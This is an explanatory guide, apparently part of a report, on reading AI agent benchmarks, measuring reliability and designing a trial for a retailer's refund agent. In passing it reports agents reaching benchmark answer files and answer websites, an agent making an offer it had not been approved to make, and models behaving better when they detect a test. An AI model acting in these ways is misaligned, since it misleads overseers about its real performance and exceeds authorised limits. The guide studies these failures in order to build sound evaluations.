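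Another problem is that developers can train models on a public benchmark's tasks, deliberately or by accident. Mercor, a company that runs its own evaluations, has extended GDPval, a public benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Opus 5 scores 85.6% on the original and 62.9% on Mercor's version. Harder tasks could explain lower scores, but they alone don't readily explain why the ranking also changes. Of the top five models on Mercor's list, Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public version and the highest on the extended one. A buyer choosing between models therefore shouldn't rely on a few points' difference on a public test.

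An average score also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often didn't, so reliability has to be measured separately. The retailer could, for example, show the agent several photographs of the same cracked table leg and see whether its decision changes.

### Reading a supplier's announcement

OpenAI says in its announcement that GPT-6 Astra can "take care of tedious tasks" such as filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. Updating customer records is close to what the retailer wants. In support, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, compared with 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

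OpenAI's results table labels Astra's 72.6% on office tasks a "partial score", which suggests that an agent earns credit for getting part of the way through a task. If so, Astra completed at most 72.6% of the tasks, and fewer if it earned any credit for unfinished ones. An agent that got 72.6% of the way through every task would get the same score without finishing any.

Suppose a test of a refund agent gives one point each for finding the order, checking the date, examining the photograph, applying the policy and paying the right sum. An agent that does the first four correctly but pays $420 instead of $240 scores 80%, even though the retailer loses $180.

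OpenAI also says that its evaluation scores are the highest achieved at any effort setting, which controls how much computing the model spends on a problem. The setting behind the best score may cost more than the retailer's cap of $0.50 in computing per request. Astra also needed roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, about half as long as Sol, while the retailer wants a decision within ten minutes. Refund requests are probably much shorter than these tasks, but Astra may still be unable to match its reported score within that limit.

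The tasks come from a subset that needs no internet access. This makes the test fair and repeatable, but it leaves out some problems that real websites cause, such as slow-loading pages and layout changes.

Elsewhere on the page, the score depends heavily on how many tries the model gets. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% with up to four. The second figure is relevant if someone can recognise the right answer among four and discard the others. That isn't possible for an agent that issues refunds, because each try would send the customer a payment.

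OpenAI's results on professional work are less impressive than its description of Astra. Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than double Sol's 18.1% and well ahead of Claude Fable 5.1's 31.4%. A buyer may infer that Astra is a large improvement, but also that the benchmark contains a lot it can't yet do. In the same table, Fable 5.1 leads Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 65.7 to 61.2. OpenAI deserves credit for including that result in an announcement that calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

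Some claims concern behaviour. OpenAI says that when instructions are unclear, Astra asks questions if the answers could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, OpenAI says, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions. This is close to the retailer's rule that the agent must ask which table is broken. However, the model decides what is consequential, and it may treat a $90 refund as trivial when the retailer cares about each one. The retailer could test the claim by sending the agent 50 ambiguous requests, leaving its questions unanswered, and counting how often it issues a refund anyway.

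The page also quotes satisfied customers, including a trading firm and a legal software company, but OpenAI chose which ones to quote. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR found when it timed software developers.

So the retailer can reasonably infer that Astra can operate ordinary software, does so better than its predecessor, and is one of the models worth trying. The retailer can't infer what share of refunds Astra would get right, how consistently it would do so, or what its mistakes would cost. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the retailer should check which version it would be buying.

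### Where the failure statistics come from

Pessimistic figures deserve the same scrutiny. Perhaps the most quoted is Gartner's June 2025 forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Gartner gave rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls as the reasons.

The announcement included a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025. Of these, 19% said their organisations had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while the remaining 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll didn't measure cancellations, and Gartner published no calculation that leads from it to 40%, so the figure is best treated as the judgment of analysts who talk to many companies. The forecast has another year to run, so nobody can yet say whether it was right.

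Even if the forecast comes true, a cancelled project doesn't necessarily mean that an agent failed. If the retailer cancels its project because a month's trial shows that the agent can't read photographs, it will have made a good decision. Gartner also warned that many suppliers were relabelling chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of suppliers were genuine. Some of the cancelled projects may therefore never have involved an agent in the sense used here.

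The claim that "95% of pilots fail" comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They studied generative AI in general during the first half of 2025, so the figure isn't specific to agents and predates the current models.

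The report says that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot reached production. The 80% that hadn't run one don't count as pilot failures. Careless readers are only partly to blame for the popular version, since the report itself says that only 5% of pilots were producing substantial value.

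The researchers also counted a tool as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved clerks some time without anyone measuring it could fall short. General-purpose chatbots did better, and nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying one. The researchers describe their figures as directionally accurate and based on interviews, not on company accounts. Project NANDA has an interest in the diagnosis because it also develops infrastructure for agents, and the report recommends systems that learn and remember as a remedy.

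None of this shows that pilots usually succeed. A failure rate of three in four would still be a good reason for the retailer to keep its first trial small, but not to skip it, because the figure mixes different tools, tasks and companies.

Low benchmark scores go out of date just as high ones do. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural designs and videos, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and a reader was still quoting that figure in a comment on Hong and colleagues' post in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5. Most clients would still be unhappy with the agent's work, but a manager who ruled out agents because of the 2.5% should reconsider. Both figures are for freelance projects, so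 they are a poor guide to how well an agent would handle refunds.

### Questions to put to a supplier

The retailer can send these questions to a supplier before agreeing to a trial. If the supplier can't answer one, the retailer will have to find the answer itself, though the supplier isn't necessarily hiding anything.

1. Which version of the model produced the score, with which tools and effort setting, and is that what we would be buying? Ask for the cost and time per task at the same setting.
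2. What share of tasks did the agent finish completely? If the supplier has only an average with partial credit, ask for the individual results.
3. How many attempts did the agent have at each task, and does the score count the first, the best or all of them?
4. Who wrote and graded the tasks, and could the model have seen them in training? Results on tasks written after the model's training are more convincing.
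5. How did you look for cheating, and did you count it as failure? An answer of "we found none" means little unless somebody read the records of the runs.
6. Did anybody help the agent during the test, for example by rewording a request or restarting a stuck run?
7. Can we see 20 failed runs that you didn't select? For a refund agent, these should include wrong payments as well as claims it merely left unfinished.
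8. How many customers have used the agent for work like ours, and how many have stopped? Ask to speak to one who stopped.
9. How much notice will we get before the model changes, and can we keep the old version while we test the new one?
10. Which of our written limits will you accept in the contract? A supplier that advertises 98% accuracy but won't commit to any error rate may have good reasons, since it doesn't control the retailer's data. It should be able to say what they are.

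## Measuring reliability separately from average success

Two suppliers could truthfully tell a furniture retailer that their agents settle 90% of refund claims correctly, even if the agents fail in very different ways. For example, Agent A might have a 90% chance of success on every claim, while Agent B always succeeds on 90% of claims and always fails on the rest. The retailer could plan around B's failures much more easily than A's.

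### Two agents with the same average

Two measures distinguish the agents. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to tests of code-writing models in 2021 and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 customer service simulation.

Rabanser and colleagues add outcome consistency, which measures how consistently repeated runs of the same task succeed or fail. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

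| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

A's pass^5 is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. B gets each claim either always right or always wrong, so its pass^5 is the same as its average success rate. Outcome consistency also counts B's repeated failures as consistent, so it means little without the average success rate.

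If the retailer finds that B's failures all involve orders paid for partly with a gift card, it can send those claims to clerks and let B settle the other 9,000 each month. A's 1,000 monthly mistakes could fall on any claim, so clerks would have to check all 10,000 to find them. A would also approve some refunds and refuse identical ones, which Rabanser and colleagues warn could damage a company's reputation and expose it to legal liability.

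B's advantage depends on somebody working out what its failures have in common. Repetition can improve A's accuracy but not B's. If A drafted each decision to pay or refuse five times before issuing any payment, and the retailer followed the majority, A would be right on 99.1% of claims, assuming its errors are independent. The same method would leave B at 90%. But the retailer would have to pay for five drafts of every claim.

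Real agents fall between A and B, and one model can be near B on some tasks and nearer A on others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each at a low reasoning effort. It completed 42 of them every time, two of them four times and six of them never. Its average was 87.2%, and allowing five attempts per task raised that only to 88.0%, so it was very close to B. The same model was much less consistent on *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), where it passed 44% of single attempts, with a pass@8 of 76% and a pass^8 of 13%. The retailer therefore can't infer from the model's name how consistent its refund agent will be.

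The better choice of model can depend on whether anyone checks the results. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested programming agents five times on each task. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. The paper concludes that Opus suits users who can check several attempts, while Astra suits those who need a single attempt to be right.

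A steady average can hide changes in individual results. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two successive rounds, yet 30 tasks had a different result the second time. Over three rounds, it passed 85.5% of tasks on average but only 78.2% in all three.

To estimate these measures from a test, *AM-Bench* (2026) counts groups of runs. If an agent succeeds in s of n runs, pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

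pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the task's pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so its pass@2 is 100%.

A handful of runs can't establish that an agent always or never succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that an agent that never succeeds in a test may still have some chance of success. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time will succeed in five out of five runs about 17% of the time.

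### How the framework measures the four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues break consistency, robustness, predictability and safety into twelve measures. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks |
| | Actions (two measures) | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs, first in the mix of actions and then in their order |
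| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions (three measures) | Success rate under the disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, among tasks with similar confidence |
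| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

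The robustness formula divides an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate, to separate robustness from capability. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 81% when customers reword their requests scores 0.9, as does one whose rate falls from 50% to 45%.

The difference between calibration and discrimination matters for oversight. An agent that states 90% confidence in every claim and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which claims to check. Agent A can't do better than this because its failures are random, and its Brier score would be 0.91. Agent B could in principle score 1 by stating full confidence in the claims it can settle and none in the others. An agent with good discrimination is useful even if its percentages are wrong, because the retailer can send clerks the claims it is least confident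 about.

For safety, the researchers multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The safety score gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. It leaves safety out because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. A hypothetical agent that scores 0.90 on each of these three dimensions and commits a high-severity violation in 1% of cases would have a safety score of 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.90 to 0.92. At 10,000 requests a month, the same agent would commit 100 high-severity violations.

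*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* goes further by not combining the measures at all. That seems right for the retailer too, because a single score would let steady computing costs make up for poor discrimination. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators of systems that act on the outside world should also assess recoverability and governability (roughly, whether the system can recover from an error and whether people can keep it under control). For example, the retailer would want to know whether its agent can cancel a mistaken payment before the bank processes it.

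### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds, cancellations or booking changes, and it succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

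Besides running every task five times, the researchers tested the agents as follows:

1. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
2. The test software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls to tools and other software.
3. It also changed the names of data fields and the formats of dates and times.
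4. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
5. GPT-4o read the records of the runs, looked for broken rules and graded how serious the errors were.

The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. On the project's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who knew only an agent's accuracy could easily misjudge its reliability.

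Calibration improved noticeably. Older models tended to claim high confidence in tasks they then failed, while recent ones, especially Claude models, gave estimates closer to their real success rates. Compliance also improved, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues describe most of the remaining violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the dashboard, ten of the 15 agents have harm scores of 0.50 or below. Those scores mean that in the runs where these agents broke rules, the worst violation averaged medium severity or higher.

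Consistency lagged, with outcome consistency ranging from 0.55 to 0.87 on the dashboard. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which would make a refund agent's work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

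These scores probably overstate the consistency of inconsistent agents slightly. With only five runs per task, chance makes some tasks look steadier than they are. Agent A's true outcome consistency is 0.64, but on average it would score about 0.71 in a five-run test. An early version of the paper reported a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, but its formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. The researchers have since corrected the formula.

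Agents remained poor at telling their successes from their failures. Their discrimination scores on the dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, while guessing would score 0.5. Recent models did better than earlier ones on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some did worse. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could modestly raise their accuracy by setting aside the tasks they were least sure of. For most of these models, a rule that sends low-confidence refunds to a clerk would therefore catch few more errors than sending the same number at random.

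Agents coped better with technical faults than with reworded instructions, but the fault test may have been easy. According to the code outline in the paper's appendix, the software that injected a fault also retried the call up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time. If so, only about 2% of calls would end in a failure that the agent had to handle. When instructions were reworded, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The likely reason is that the airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different search on the open web. A refund agent also has few valid actions, which is encouraging for the retailer.

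A single model's results can also differ widely between benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

### What faulty answer keys do to the results

Rabanser and colleagues also compared results on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks with results on the full set, which includes tasks with wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. On the verified tasks, accuracy was significantly higher, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. Calibration improved most, which makes sense because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

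Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. One reason may be how outcome consistency is calculated. If an agent gives the same correct answer five times and a faulty answer key marks it wrong each time, its consistency score is still 1. A high consistency score therefore doesn't show that the answer key is right.

The retailer could easily make the same mistake by grading its refund agent against clerks' past decisions, since clerks make errors too. If a clerk wrongly refused a refund, an agent that approves it will look both inaccurate and overconfident. Before blaming the agent, the retailer should have a second person review the claims on which the agent and the clerk disagree, along with some on which they agree, since both may be wrong.

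Test results can also be too favourable to the agent. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA software, it found that agents could reach the answers in three ways. A folder they could open contained the answer file, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark they were taking, and some agents went directly to websites that hosted the answers. The team closed these gaps before publishing its final results. The retailer should likewise remove the clerk's decision, and any later note that reveals it, from the records it shows the agent.

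### What is known about newer models

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Princeton University notes that it hadn't yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The dashboard therefore had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the kind of models the retailer would be offered. Other benchmarks have tested newer models repeatedly, though most measure only consistency.

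*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated working day. Another model plays their colleagues, who send messages, make requests and hold different kinds of authority. The 100 tasks are technically easy, but the agent must know what it may decide, promise or share. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, succeeded in 68.2% of single runs. Across three runs, it solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times.

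In one task, the agent acts as a television programming director who must handle a displaced show. It may not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check in one run and made the unapproved offer in the other two. In one of those two, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it. The retailer's rule against paying without a required approval also requires the agent to hold back from an action it could easily take.

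When Barres and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, failures to take required actions fell by 30%, while failures to refrain from forbidden ones fell by only 10%. The study's failure rates probably overstate how often agents fail at ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. But this selection doesn't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of failure.

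*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports more encouraging results on 467 tasks that require long chains of calls to other software, with later calls depending on earlier ones. When the measure changed from average success to success in all five runs, the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, while the score of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell by 26.3. The smaller model's drop conflicts with the Princeton finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. The leading models' results suggest that the best models can now be very consistent on some technical work.

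A refund agent has to do both kinds of work. Looking up an order and calculating the refund resemble the tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*. Refusing an insistent customer, or waiting for a clerk who hasn't replied, is closer to the tasks in *CoworkerBench*, so the retailer should test those situations separately.

### Limits and objections

Rabanser's team at Princeton accepts that two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, adds that neither covers fields such as healthcare or law, where reliability matters more and failures take different forms. Rabanser's team advises organisations to build tests from their own data, which is also the best answer to this criticism.

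The experiment used only one agent design per benchmark, and results can change a good deal when the same model runs in different software. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks of reproducing the results of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 got 94.9% right in one design and 51.3% in another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two designs, but its results differed between them on 12 of the 39 tasks. The retailer should therefore test the complete agent it would deploy, and test it again if the supplier changes the surrounding software.

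The same study, by a team that overlaps with the Princeton group, applied parts of the reliability framework to five OpenAI models. The models succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%. Most agents in the τ-bench experiment were overconfident instead. For each of the five OpenAI models, stated confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. A confidence threshold that works for one agent may be useless for another, and self-reported confidence may not be a good basis for escalation at all. Rabanser and colleagues defend their use of it by arguing that ordinary customers of these models usually have no practical alternative.

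The PREreview critic points out that a model used to judge safety must itself be reliable at assessing harm. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without giving them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. A judge that did have specific checks matched the agreed verdict of human reviewers on 97.8% of individual rulings, and where it misjudged a whole run, it was too lenient. GPT-4o had specific rules to apply in the Princeton experiment, so its verdicts on compliance are probably more trustworthy than a general impression. Its severity grades depend more on judgment. For many rules, the retailer can avoid the problem by checking the payment ledger instead of asking a model.

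The PREreview critic also questions the equal weights in the overall score and asks whether some of the twelve measures overlap, which would count the same quality twice. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the choices are partly subjective and invite users to change the weights. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. For refunds, the retailer should care a great deal about consistent outcomes but could tolerate some variation in the order of the agent's steps.

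An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so a more fundamental objection is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents haven't reached perfect accuracy on realistic work, and that below it two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an autonomous agent in a high-stakes setting would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before its unpredictability stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They acknowledge that a linear projection of their own results would put agents at full reliability in about three years, but they don't think the trend will be linear.

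The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the minimum possible outcome consistency rises with accuracy. The lowest possible true score is 0.64 for an agent that averages 90% and 0.96 for one that averages 99%. Nadgir and colleagues also found that more accurate agents were more consistent, although they compared only five. Measuring consistency separately therefore adds less on work where agents rarely fail.

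But higher capability may not improve every part of reliability. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models with Epoch AI's index of general capability. The index correlated strongly with how well models did on most checks (0.87), but only weakly with whether they kept confidences (0.30). The second figure is tentative because it rests on just 36 checks. Even at 99% accuracy, the retailer's agent would make 100 wrong decisions a month. The number of clerks the retailer needs would depend on whether those errors fall on one recognisable kind of claim or could fall on any claim. How the errors are distributed matters more as the agent gains autonomy.

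Engineers have traditionally defined reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that they couldn't apply this definition to agents in general, because it requires a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of demand and fixed operating conditions. The retailer is in a better position because its written expectations define failure, its past claims show what customers ask for, and it controls which tools the agent can use. If it tests the agent on enough of its own claims, it can estimate how often the agent will fail at this particular job.

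## Running a trial that can support a promise

A trial can support a promise such as "at most 0.5% of requests end in a wrong refusal" only if the test cases resemble the agent's future work and there are enough of them. The furniture retailer, whose figures are all invented, plans its trial in five steps:

1. Draw past claims at random, then add rare and awkward ones.
2. Fix the grading rules before the agent sees any of the claims.
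3. Run each claim several times.
4. Make a shadow run on new claims as they arrive.
5. Let the agent handle a small share of live claims.

### Choosing and grading the claims

The retailer draws 600 claims at random from the past year, so the sample covers both Christmas returns and quiet months. If 2% of claims involve a gift card, the sample will contain only about a dozen, too few to show how well the agent handles them. The retailer therefore adds 150 difficult claims, such as those involving gift cards, orders with two identical tables, or photographs too dark to show anything. It reports these results separately because including them in the main results would make the agent look worse than it would be on an ordinary day. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends the same order: test representative conditions first, then deliberately test conditions in which failures are more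 likely or more severe.

Some of the claims in the trial should be invalid, because an agent tested only on valid claims could get full marks by paying every one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to include both cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't.

The retailer can check that its rules are clear enough by having two clerks grade the same 50 claims independently. If they disagree about whether a scratch counts as damage, the policy needs to define damage more clearly before anyone can fairly mark the agent wrong. The grading rules should also list what to check. In Anthropic's example of a refund test, the checks include whether the agent verified the customer's identity, whether the refund went through, and whether it was for $100 or less.

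Fixed rules will sometimes give a silly result. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome than the expected answer. If this happens in the retailer's trial, the retailer should count the case as a failure and change the rule for the next trial.

### What each stage can reveal

Replaying stored claims is cheap and harms nobody, but each later stage can reveal problems that a replay can't.

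| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past claims | Wrong decisions, and different decisions on the same claim | How customers would have answered the agent's own questions |
| Simulated customers | Trouble in long or difficult conversations | Faults in the real payment system |
| Shadow run | Missing data, needless escalations, and changes in the mix of claims | How customers react to the agent's decisions |
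| Limited live pilot | Effects on customers, payments and clerks' workload | Failures too rare to appear in a small pilot |

The simulated customers are an optional step between the replay and the shadow run. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank uses them to test customer service agents. A language model plays the customer and reacts to whatever the agent writes, and the simulator returns invented results when the agent calls a tool. Nubank sets a criterion in advance, and only versions that meet it go on to a live test. The bank screened alternative models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then tried the chosen one on real customers. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction.

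Simulated and real scores also correlated strongly across four versions of an earlier agent, but that is a small sample, and two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator. The retailer would also need a different measure of success, because customers would rarely ask for a person if a refund agent paid every claim.

Another weakness of simulations is that AI systems can typically tell when someone is testing them, and behave better when they can tell, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) found that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of behaviour from tests of ability, often because the test environment looks fake. A customer called Test Customer with order number 12345 is an obvious clue, and real claims in a shadow run contain fewer such clues.

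*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to introducing agents in smaller companies, calls the shadow run "the most important discipline". It can expose problems such as fragile connections to other software and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. At the retailer, clerks decide each claim as usual, without seeing the agent's decision, and the software stores both. If the clerks could see the agent's decision, they might follow it, and their agreement with the agent would then mean little.

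A shadow run, which medical researchers call a silent trial, can catch failures that testing during development misses. *The silent trial*, published in 2022, describes a model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. This model only made predictions, but a refund agent could fail in the same way if customers started sending videos instead of photographs. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found that silent trials still vary widely in method, so there is no standard procedure to copy.

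In the live pilot, the agent deals with real customers for the first time. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a cautious way to begin, in which the system works through the case but a person always reviews the action that completes it. The retailer could send a random 5% of new claims to the agent and have a clerk approve every payment and refusal.

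*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that organisations decide in advance what would stop a limited rollout. For the retailer, one payment without a required approval might be enough. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that they need a working way to undo the change. Here, that means the clerks can take back the agent's share of claims the same day.

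### How many successes a promise needs

If an agent gets a share *p* of claims right and the claims are independent, its chance of getting *n* right in a row is *p*^*n*. An agent that is right 95% of the time has a 4.8% chance of getting 59 in a row right, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. So if an agent gets 59 in a row right, either its true success rate is at least 95% or it had a lucky run with a probability below 5%. The result therefore supports a success rate of at least 95% at 95% confidence.

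To find the success rate that any unbroken run of successes supports, set *p*^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Success rate supported at 95% confidence | Wrong decisions this still allows in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 74% | 2,600 |
| 59 | 95% | 500 |
| 299 | 99% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 10 |

If a trial of more than about 30 cases has no failures, a shortcut is to assume that the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) uses the formal version, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works when there are some failures.

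One flawless demonstration shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system's success rate is at least 5%. Anthropic suggests that developers begin with 20 to 50 test cases, which is sensible for finding obvious faults early. But even 50 successes out of 50 raise that lower bound only to 94%.

The retailer has set separate limits for wrong refusals and wrong payments. It needs 598 claims without a wrong refusal to support a rate of at most 0.5%, and 199 without a wrong payment to support a rate of at most 1.5%. The 600 random claims are just enough for both, provided the agent makes no mistakes.

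That condition is hard to meet. An agent that wrongly refuses 0.25% of requests has half the error rate the retailer allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 598 claims without a wrong refusal. With a larger sample of 3,000 claims, the retailer could accept up to eight wrong refusals at the same level of confidence, and the same agent would pass about 66% of the time. The shadow run will collect 3,000 claims in about nine days, so most of the effort will go into establishing which decisions were right.

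Some trials will be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and passes 45 of 50 tests. It scores 90%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Because that range extends below 85%, the paper classes the result as "inconclusive". The retailer should plan for this outcome from the start and decide what to do if it happens, which will usually be to test more and grant no extra autonomy in the meantime.

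All these figures assume that the claims are independent and representative. If the agent succeeds in all five runs of each of the 600 claims, the retailer can conclude that it probably gets at least 99.5% of claims right five times in a row. A supplier might present the 3,000 successes as support for 99.9%, but repeating the same claims will never reveal a failure on a kind of claim that isn't among them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* therefore keeps the uncertainty from the choice of tasks separate from the uncertainty between runs. New claims can also depend on one another. A hundred claims from the same courier breakdown give the retailer little more information than a handful would.

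The calculation also assumes that the retailer runs the test once. An agent that succeeds exactly 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a 59-claim test. If the team repeats the test ten times with fresh claims and reports the best result, the chance rises to 39%.

### Rare disasters need limits on access

Suppose one mistaken command could erase the retailer's order records. If the agent issued that command once in 100,000 requests, the retailer could expect to lose its records about every ten months. To support a promise of a lower rate, the retailer would need roughly 300,000 requests without an incident. That would take two and a half years, which is longer than any sensible trial.

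The retailer can instead give the agent an account without permission to delete records. The risk then depends on whether that restriction works, which is much easier to test than the model's judgement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* compares a well-managed agent to a junior operator with careful instructions and the access rights of an untrusted computer account.

The retailer should try to get around its limits before relying on them. A tester could ask the payment tool for $99.99, then $100, then two payments of $60 on the same order. If the tool allows the two payments, the agent can exceed the $100 limit without any single payment reaching it. A cap on total daily refunds would contain the damage from many small mistakes.

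Limits on access can't prevent every kind of harm. An agent that handles refunds has to be able to refuse them, so the retailer still has to measure how often the agent does so wrongly.

### Users' impressions of speed

The clerks' opinions after a few weeks with the agent are useful for finding problems, but they are a poor measure of how much time it saves.

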